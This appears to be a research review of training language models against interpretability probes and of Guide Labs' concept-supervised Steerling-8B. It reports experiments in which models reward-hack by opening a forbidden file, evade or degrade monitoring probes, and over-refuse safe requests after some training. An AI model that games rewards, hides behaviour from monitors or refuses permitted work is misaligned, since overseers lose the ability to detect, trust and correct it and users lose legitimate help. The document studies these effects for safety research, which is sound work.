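Eliezer Yudkowsky and Zvi Mowshowitz, who write about AI risk, have argued against using interpretability tools in training. Mowshowitz calls it "the most forbidden technique". *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

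A probe measures a behaviour only indirectly, so training can lower the probe's reading with or without changing the behaviour. The developer cannot tell which has happened from the reading alone. In several experiments, including those with adversarial classifiers, detectors became less reliable after models were trained against them.

The developer may also lose an independent check on the model. A model's internals can serve as a separate test when training uses only its outputs, but if training uses the internals too and the warning signs disappear, it is hard to know whether the problem has gone. This matters most for traits such as dishonesty, which are difficult to judge from text alone. A commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* adds that AI companies tend to adopt a useful method unless someone has already shown that it causes this kind of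 damage. A technique that seemed to stop reward hacking could then spread before anyone had a reliable way to test it.

Neel Nanda, who wrote that essay, replies that all training optimises some imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, and he sees no fundamental reason to allow this for a model's outputs but forbid it for its internals. He also questions how much would be lost, since he doesn't yet trust any existing lie detector. The concern remains, though, because a tool that is unreliable today could become an important check later.

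### Fixed and updated probes

Nanda worries more about methods that regularly retrain the probe than about those that keep it fixed. After training against a fixed probe, a developer can probably train a new one that works, but repeatedly retraining the probe might eventually leave nothing for any probe to detect. He still expects retraining to make the method more effective.

Libon and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, compared training against a fixed probe with training against a probe updated after every step. They used two language models that readily answer harmful requests, and added a loss that was high whenever the probe classified the model's own answer as harmful. With a fixed probe, this loss fell to zero, but harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Updating the probe reduced harmfulness substantially. In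 a separate experiment, training against updated probes raised a model's honesty score from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe.

Libon and colleagues then trained new probes on the finished models. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmful answer higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. For harmfulness, the new probes scored 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 to 0.89 on the original models. For dishonesty, they scored 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99. The damage that Nanda feared from retraining did not appear in these runs, though longer training might still cause it.

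The models rarely refused harmful requests outright, and often changed the subject or produced broken text instead. One model answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas. The loss penalised harmful answers but didn't specify what a good answer would be.

### Separating the judge from the learner

Libon and colleagues kept the probe fixed in one version of their experiment but still applied it to a changing model. In the hallucination experiment, the probe read a frozen model, so training could not alter the activations used to compute the reward.

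Byrnes gives a theoretical argument for this kind of separation, based on the human brain. He proposes that the brain stores beliefs and desires in different places and updates them differently. Compassion can then reward a person for believing that a friend is happy without directly changing that belief. If an AI system had a similar division, an interpretability tool could read the beliefs and produce a reward that changed only the desires. Byrnes accepts that ordinary language models have no such division and considers straightforward training on their internals a very bad idea. He later added that the separation gives only partial protection, because rewards can still reinforce bad behaviour that the tool misses.

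*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026), a study from Goodfire, provides the most direct test. A model had to combine numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave only a range containing the target, but the model could cheat by opening a forbidden file that stated it exactly. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the cheating rate from about 15 to 100 per cent within ten updates. The team instead subtracted from the reward a cheating score computed from the model's activations. In some runs the gradient also flowed through this score into the activations, while in others the score affected only the reward. The team made a similar comparison for harmful answers.

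| Unwanted behaviour | Use of the internal score | Original probe before training | Original probe after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the forbidden file | With gradients through the score | 0.98 | 0.57 |
| Opening the forbidden file | Reward only | 0.98 | 0.87 to 0.90 |
| Harmful answers | With gradients through the score | 0.87 | 0.58 to 0.64 |
| Harmful answers | Reward only | 0.87 | 0.84 to 0.86 |

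The figures are balanced accuracies for the forbidden file and AUROCs for harmful answers, and guessing scores 0.5 on both. All the methods nearly eliminated cheating, so the drop in cheating did not indicate whether the original probe still worked. New linear probes worked well in every case.

In some reward-only runs the score came from a separate frozen model, and in others it came from the model in training. The original probe kept working about equally well in both. Blocking the gradient therefore seems to matter more for the probe than freezing a copy, at least over runs of this length.

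Training with a frozen copy does not guarantee good behaviour either. On one model, it reduced harmfulness from 0.70 to 0.01, compared with 0.16 for the method of Libon and colleagues. But models trained with a frozen copy refused 14 to 20 per cent of safe requests, and after much longer training, their answers became moralising passages or repeated refusals. The harmfulness results come from one seed per setting.

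### An easier alternative

Nanda also argues that an intervention is more likely to keep working if the model has another good way to do its task. In the forbidden-file experiment, the model could instead learn that the target was always the lowest number in the range. With the internal score in the reward, honest solutions rose to between 96 and 98 per cent. The models also cheated much less on chess puzzles, which they had never trained on.

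Fel and colleagues found a similar result for sycophancy in OLMo-3-7B. A stage of training on pairs of better and worse answers makes this model more sycophantic, although fewer than 1 per cent of the answers look sycophantic on their own. Filtering the data therefore helped little. The team instead added a penalty on how much the model's preference for the better answer depends on a sycophancy direction v:

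L = L_task + λ · average of [(∇s · v)(h · v)]²

Here s is the strength of the preference, and ∇s · v measures how much s would change if the activations h moved along v. The penalty is zero if the preference doesn't depend on v, even if the model still represents sycophancy. Sycophancy stayed at its earlier level, and the model kept the gains in ability from that stage of training. The original direction's AUROC for detecting sycophancy fell only from 0.981 to 0.931, and a new probe detected it perfectly.

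These results fit Nanda's argument, as does CAFT's success against emergent misalignment, which he cites. They support it only indirectly, because none of the experiments varied how easy the alternative was while holding all else fixed.

### Keeping some tools out of training

Goodfire's answer to the loss of an independent check is to use one set of interpretability techniques for training and another for testing. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, tried a simple version with the language model Gemma-3-1B. They trained it to prefer less toxic answers, as judged by either a text classifier or by probes, and kept two other probes out of training. Toxic answers fell from 23 per cent to the following levels:

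| Judge used in training | Toxic answers | AUROC of held-out probes | AUROC of new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The held-out probes still worked after training on other probes. They worked less well after training on the text classifier, which never used the model's internals, so keeping interpretability out of training doesn't guarantee that probes will still work afterward. Wehner and Fritz used only one seed and describe the results as noisy.

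The held-out probes are also a weak test of independence, because they had the same design as the training probes and were meant to detect the same trait. Nanda points out that nonlinear probes or entirely different techniques might still work if linear probes stop working. A developer who wants an independent check would need to test such a technique on a model trained against probes, using a behaviour that can be verified by other means. Fel and colleagues tested models with up to 32 billion parameters, and leave open whether probes would still work as well in the largest models and training runs.

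## Concept supervision throughout language-model pretraining, 2026

Most of the methods above separate a few labelled topics or traits, and many start from a finished model. Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable language models, instead labelled an entire pretraining corpus with tens of thousands of concepts and trained on the labels from the beginning. It describes the resulting model, Steerling-8B, in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, first released in June 2026, and argues that its models become easier to understand as they grow. The experiments support part of this claim, but the main measure of how much the model uses its concepts also counts unnamed concepts.

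### A concept library built from text

No existing concept library covered a whole pretraining corpus in fine detail, so Guide Labs built one, called Atlas:

1. The team split 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks, usually of about 150 tokens. Mistral-Small-3.1, an open language model, tagged each chunk with short phrases for properties such as its subject, purpose and tone. This produced 14 million distinct tags.
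2. The team grouped similar tags, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog", into 80,000 clusters and dropped about 17,000 that Mistral rated as incoherent. Mistral named the rest, and the team merged near-duplicates until about 33,000 concepts remained.
3. A smaller model learned to predict the concepts from text and labelled about 11 billion chunks, or more than a trillion tokens.

The final list has 33,732 labels. Nearly all name subjects, and 38 per cent belong to science. About 80 labels describe tone, 38 cover references to demographic groups, and only 8 relate to AI alignment. The library therefore offers much finer control over what a text is about than over how a model behaves.

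Mistral also rated how well the labels fit their chunks, from 1 (absent) to 5 (central). The original tags averaged 3.62. The smaller model's labels, which supervised Steerling-8B, averaged 2.94 on new text. The team counts any rating of 2 or more as a success, although its instructions to Mistral define 2 as a weak or tangential connection. Human raters gave scores about 0.4 points higher than Mistral's.

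A separate study tested whether the concepts make sense to people. For each of 100 concepts, participants saw only the words that are unusually common in its chunks. The team ranked these words by lift, P(w|c)/P(w), which is a word's frequency in text about the concept divided by its frequency in all text. In 55 per cent of responses, participants judged the words to form a recognisable concept. In blind ratings for 34 of the concepts, Mistral's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other participants averaged 3.50, and the names of similar but different concepts averaged 2.72 or less.

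### How the concept module splits a prediction

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens. It writes text in blocks of 64 tokens and can fill in each block in any order. In an ordinary model, the final activations h go straight to the output layer, which gives every possible token a score called a logit. In Steerling-8B, a concept module first splits h into three parts:

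h = k̂ + û + ε

The known part, k̂, is the sum of kᵢKᵢ over the labelled concepts, where Kᵢ is the direction of concept i and kᵢ, between 0 and 1, is its activation. The unknown part, û, has the same form but uses 101,196 unlabelled concepts, whose meanings emerge during training. The residual, ε, is the remainder.

The output layer is linear, so the logit of token y splits in the same way. If W_y holds the layer's weights for that token,

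ℓ_y = k̂ · W_y + û · W_y + ε · W_y

Here is an illustrative sum for the token "oven" in a recipe:

| Part | Activation | Score at full activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known: baking | 0.9 | 4 | 3.6 |
| Known: kitchen equipment | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Known: legal language | 0.2 | −3 | −0.6 |
| All unknown concepts | | | 4.5 |
| Residual | | | 1.5 |
| Logit | | | 10.0 |

Removing "baking" while keeping everything else fixed lowers the logit to 6.4, as the table predicts. But the residual is h minus the two concept parts, so recomputing it after the removal would increase it by the removed amount and return the logit to 10.

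An exact sum is therefore no evidence that the concepts are the right ones. Random directions would also give one, because the residual makes up any difference. With the residual included, the output layer receives the same h as it would without the module. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* says that the module "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts", but this overlooks the unlabelled concepts and the residual.

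The team tested a stricter version without the residual in a model with about 1.5 billion parameters. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of plausible sentence endings, levelled off at about 31 per cent, compared with 36 per cent when the residual was included. Random guessing gives 25 per cent. The team kept the residual but switched it off at random during training to reduce the model's reliance on it.

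### The four terms of the loss

The full pretraining loss is

L = L_LM + λ₁L_concept + λ₂L_rec + λ₃L_indep

and the team set all three weights to 1. The language-modelling loss, L_LM, penalises wrong predictions of the masked tokens.

The concept loss has to deal with labels that apply to a whole chunk and don't show which tokens express the concept. It therefore combines the activations kₜ of a concept at the chunk's masked tokens into the probability that the concept occurs at least once:

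k_chunk = 1 − ∏ₜ (1 − kₜ)

With activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 at three tokens, this is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. If the chunk has the label, the loss for that concept is −ln 0.64 = 0.45.

The reconstruction loss, L_rec, trains the unknown part to capture what the labels leave out. The unknown part's target is h minus the known part that the true labels would give, and the loss is the squared distance from that target.

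The independence loss, L_indep, penalises covariance between the known and unknown parts. It trains only the unknown part, so it doesn't directly change the labelled concepts. It detects only linear relationships.

Early in training the model predicts concepts poorly, so the output layer often receives the known part computed from the true labels. The probability of this substitution fell from 1 to 0.5 during pretraining and to 0 in a later stage. The substitution also discourages leakage, because training on the language-modelling loss can't add extra information to a value computed from labels.

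### Five conditions for inherent interpretability

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* calls a model inherently interpretable if its explanations meet five conditions:

| Condition | Requirement | How one can establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The variables in the explanation help compute the output | By construction |
| Agreement | The explanation predicts the effect of an edit | By construction, for edits at the concept layer |
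| Validity | Training prepared the model for that kind of edit | By design of the training, then testing |
| Interpretation | Each name describes what its variable encodes | By measurement |
| Coverage | The variables account for a large enough share of the output | By measurement |

The sum of contributions exactly predicts an edit's effect only when the edit is made at the concept layer. An edit to an earlier layer passes through nonlinear computations, so the sum no longer predicts its effect.

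Validity depends on the edit, because Steerling-8B was trained with masked words, but pretraining never added a concept's direction to the activations. When the team added such directions in a late checkpoint, about a third of the tested concepts never became active at any strength. The definition also sets no threshold for coverage, so the same model can pass or fail depending on the threshold chosen.

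### Scaling from small models to Steerling-8B

To measure how the module affects loss as compute grows, the team trained an ordinary next-token predictor and a diffusion model, each with and without the module. For each of these four model families, the team trained several sizes of model at each of four compute budgets and estimated the lowest loss that any size could reach at each budget. It then fitted a power law, L = a·C^α, to the family's four estimates, where L is the loss and C is the compute. A more negative α means that the loss falls faster as compute increases.

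| Model type | α without the module | α with the module |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token predictor | −0.060 | −0.070 |
| Diffusion model | −0.053 | −0.072 |

Taken literally, these exponents mean that the models with concepts catch up as compute grows, but the team doesn't claim this. The library is the same size in every model, so the module takes up about 89 per cent of the parameters in the smallest model but only 4 per cent in Steerling-8B. This handicaps the smallest models and makes the curve too steep. The team concludes that the module shifts the exponents by a small, fixed amount and doesn't impose a growing penalty.

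The compute budgets listed for the four families run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50, although the paper describes the range as three orders of magnitude. The experiments show no growing penalty over this range. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²² operations, but the paper does not compare it with an ordinary model of that size trained on the same data, so the penalty at 8 billion parameters is unmeasured.

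The team also tracked four measures of interpretability. Two are the concept and independence losses on new text. Concept contribution is the share of the logit that comes from the known and unknown concepts together. For concept alignment, Mistral rates from 1 to 5 how well the tokens that a concept's direction most promotes match its name. All four improved with compute in both families with concepts. The team then used the small diffusion models to predict the results for Steerling-8B:

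| Measure | Predicted from compute | Predicted from size and data | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Concept alignment (higher is better) | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

The independence loss was better than the prediction from compute, a result the paper highlights. But it was much worse than the prediction from model size and data, which fitted the small models more closely.

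Longer training did not steadily improve Steerling-8B either. Alignment peaked near 4 in the first third of pretraining and ended at 3.73, and the independence loss rose sharply in the final third. The team attributes the rise to its training schedules, which by then masked most of the input and replaced fewer predictions with true labels. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also fell by about a quarter from its peak.

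A further 150 billion tokens of training, with less masking and more mathematics and code, raised MMLU from 29.8 to 46.4 per cent and lowered the independence loss from 1.91 to 1.55. Instruction fine-tuning then raised the independence loss to 2.86. The training recipe, as well as scale, therefore affects how well the known and unknown parts stay separate.

### The gap to comparable models

Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 per cent on seven benchmarks before instruction tuning. Six open models of similar size, released between 2023 and 2025, ranged from 48.2 per cent for LLaMA2 7B to 67.3 per cent for OLMo 2 7B. They averaged 57.8 per cent, which is the basis for the team's statement that Steerling-8B comes within about 10 per cent of its peers. The six models used 2 to 16 times as much compute as Steerling-8B.

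The gap is wider on some tests. On MMLU, Steerling-8B scored 46.4 per cent and LLaDA 8B, another diffusion model, scored 65.9. After instruction tuning, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6 per cent on six benchmarks, while five peer models averaged 45.4. Because the models differ in data, compute and training methods, these gaps don't isolate the effect of the concept module.

### How much passes through named concepts

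Concept contribution adds up absolute values:

(|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y|) / (|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y| + |ε · W_y|)

In the "oven" example, the measure is 8.5/10 = 0.85, but the known concepts contribute only 4.0 of the 10, or 0.40. Steerling-8B's 0.876 likewise does not show how much comes from the known concepts. Neither does the figure in the release post, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B*, which attributes over 84 per cent of the contribution to the concept module.

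Taking absolute values can also hide cancellation. If the known part contributes 10, the unknown part −9 and the residual 1, the logit is 2 and half of it comes from the residual, but the measure is still 19/20, or 0.95.

Some of the unknown concepts turn out to be meaningful. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports concepts for British spelling, for "you" in six languages and for broken Unicode text. But the labels don't fix these meanings in advance, so people have to work them out after training, as they do for the features of a sparse autoencoder.

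### Measures that overlap with the training objective

Training directly optimises the concept and independence losses, so their improvement mainly shows that the optimisation worked. The reconstruction loss also tends to increase concept contribution by shrinking the residual.

A concept loss of 0.002 is also close to what a model could achieve by ignoring the text. The loss is averaged over 33,732 concepts, nearly all of them absent from any given chunk. In tests, the labelling model predicted about eight concepts per chunk. Giving every concept a probability of 8/33,732 for every chunk would produce a loss of about 0.0022.

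Concept alignment is the most informative of the four measures, since no pretraining loss directly ties a concept to particular tokens. After pretraining, however, the team trained the model to respond to steering by adding a concept's direction at tokens that express the concept. One loss trained the model to activate the concept, and a second, which comes close to training concept alignment directly, made the concept's high-lift words more likely.

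Mistral made the tags, named the concepts, and judged both the alignment and the steering. Anything it consistently misses could therefore affect both the labels and the scores, and the small human study is the only outside check. Guide Labs also has a commercial interest in the results. Plant and Guo, who co-wrote the paper, announced a platform built on Steerling-8B in *Introducing Clarity* (2026), with access initially by invitation.

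### Leakage and side effects

The paper treats leakage as a failure of interpretation. In its example, a concept named "sports" also carries hidden information about gender, so its numerical contribution is correct but its name is incomplete. None of the four measures tests for this. The independence loss would miss the information about gender inside "sports" because it compares the known part as a whole with the unknown part.

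Leakage could be lower or higher than in a strict concept bottleneck. The unknown concepts and the residual can carry information that the labels omit, so less of it may end up in the named concepts. But the last stages of training no longer substitute true labels for the predicted activations, so the language-modelling loss can put extra information into them. Leakage scores such as those of Parisini and colleagues could help determine which effect is larger.

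The steering tests have a similar gap. They used 72 random concepts, and Mistral scored the presence of the concept and the quality of the text, each from 0 to 2.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, after pretraining | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, after pretraining | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after the later training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering produced the concept more strongly than naming it in the prompt, but substantially reduced quality. The scores don't measure whether other concepts changed too, which is the central question for disentanglement. While designing its method for suppressing concepts, the team found that subtracting a concept for academic publishing from the logits made unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" more likely. The team now lowers the logits of only the tokens that the concept promotes.

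### Below the concept layer

The module comes after all 32 layers of the network. It can show that "baking" raised the score of "oven", but not how those layers arrived at "baking". The paper says that it doesn't claim to make the entire model understandable.

The module's 134,928 known and unknown directions share a space of 4,096 dimensions, so many of them have to overlap and can interfere with one another. The paper nevertheless claims that the module avoids superposition by construction, because each concept has its own direction.

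A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training activations to match labels could make a model look interpretable even if the labelled concepts don't drive its decisions. Steering partly answers this objection, because adding a concept's direction changes the text, but it doesn't show that the network relies on the concept without steering.

### Whether supervision has to start in pretraining

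Guide Labs argues that fine-tuning has to restructure existing representations, while pretraining can shape them as they form. It trained all the models in its scaling experiments from scratch, so those experiments don't test this argument. *Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a study from Harvard and Guide Labs, comes closer to testing it. The models in the study build each prediction from a few learned vectors called prototypes, and extra losses keep the prototypes close to the activations of real training text.

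On children's stories, the team compared a prototype model trained from scratch with versions that added prototypes to a finished model. All predicted text about equally well. In the model trained from scratch, prototypes supplied 94 per cent of the support for the correct token, and their average similarity to the closest real activations was 0.99. In the other versions, the figures were 60 to 72 per cent and at most 0.47. However, training in those versions updated only the output weights, the prototypes and, in some cases, a small adapter. The experiment therefore shows that training the rest of the network together with the prototypes helps, but not that this joint training has to begin at the first step.

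The study of two Pythia models by Wang and colleagues gives indirect evidence on timing. Their measure, Concept Energy, starts from the share π of the squared gradient that lies along the directions a probe uses for a concept. If the concept takes up r of a layer's d dimensions, random directions would capture a share of r/d on average. Wang and colleagues calculate

E = log₂[π / (r/d)]

for the real probe and for a control probe trained on random labels. Concept Energy is the difference between the two values. For example, ten directions in a layer of 1,000 dimensions would capture 1 per cent of the squared gradient by chance. If the real probe's directions capture 8 per cent and the control's 2 per cent, Concept Energy is 3 − 1 = 2, which means that the gradient is four times as concentrated on the concept as on the control.

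Concept Energy peaked before the steepest rise in decodability for 11 of the 12 concepts in Pythia-410M and 9 in Pythia-1B. This result depends on using the first peak. The counts fall to 8 and 7 with the highest peak, and to 4 in both models with the point at which half of the total positive Concept Energy has accumulated.

About 45 per cent of the curves for individual layers had more than one peak, and some peaks came long after decodability had levelled off. This suggests that later training can still affect a concept, and favours continued supervision over a short early intervention. But Concept Energy describes where the gradient is concentrated, not whether the model uses the concept or how easily an extra loss could shift the concept.

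Steerling-8B learned its concepts from the start of pretraining. After 1.2 trillion tokens, the team added four steering phases to teach the model to respond to edits of those concepts. Each phase lasted 90 steps, and together they used about 1.6 billion tokens. In a shorter test run, adding these phases raised the harmonic mean of the steering scores from 1.09 to 1.19 and left benchmark accuracy almost unchanged.
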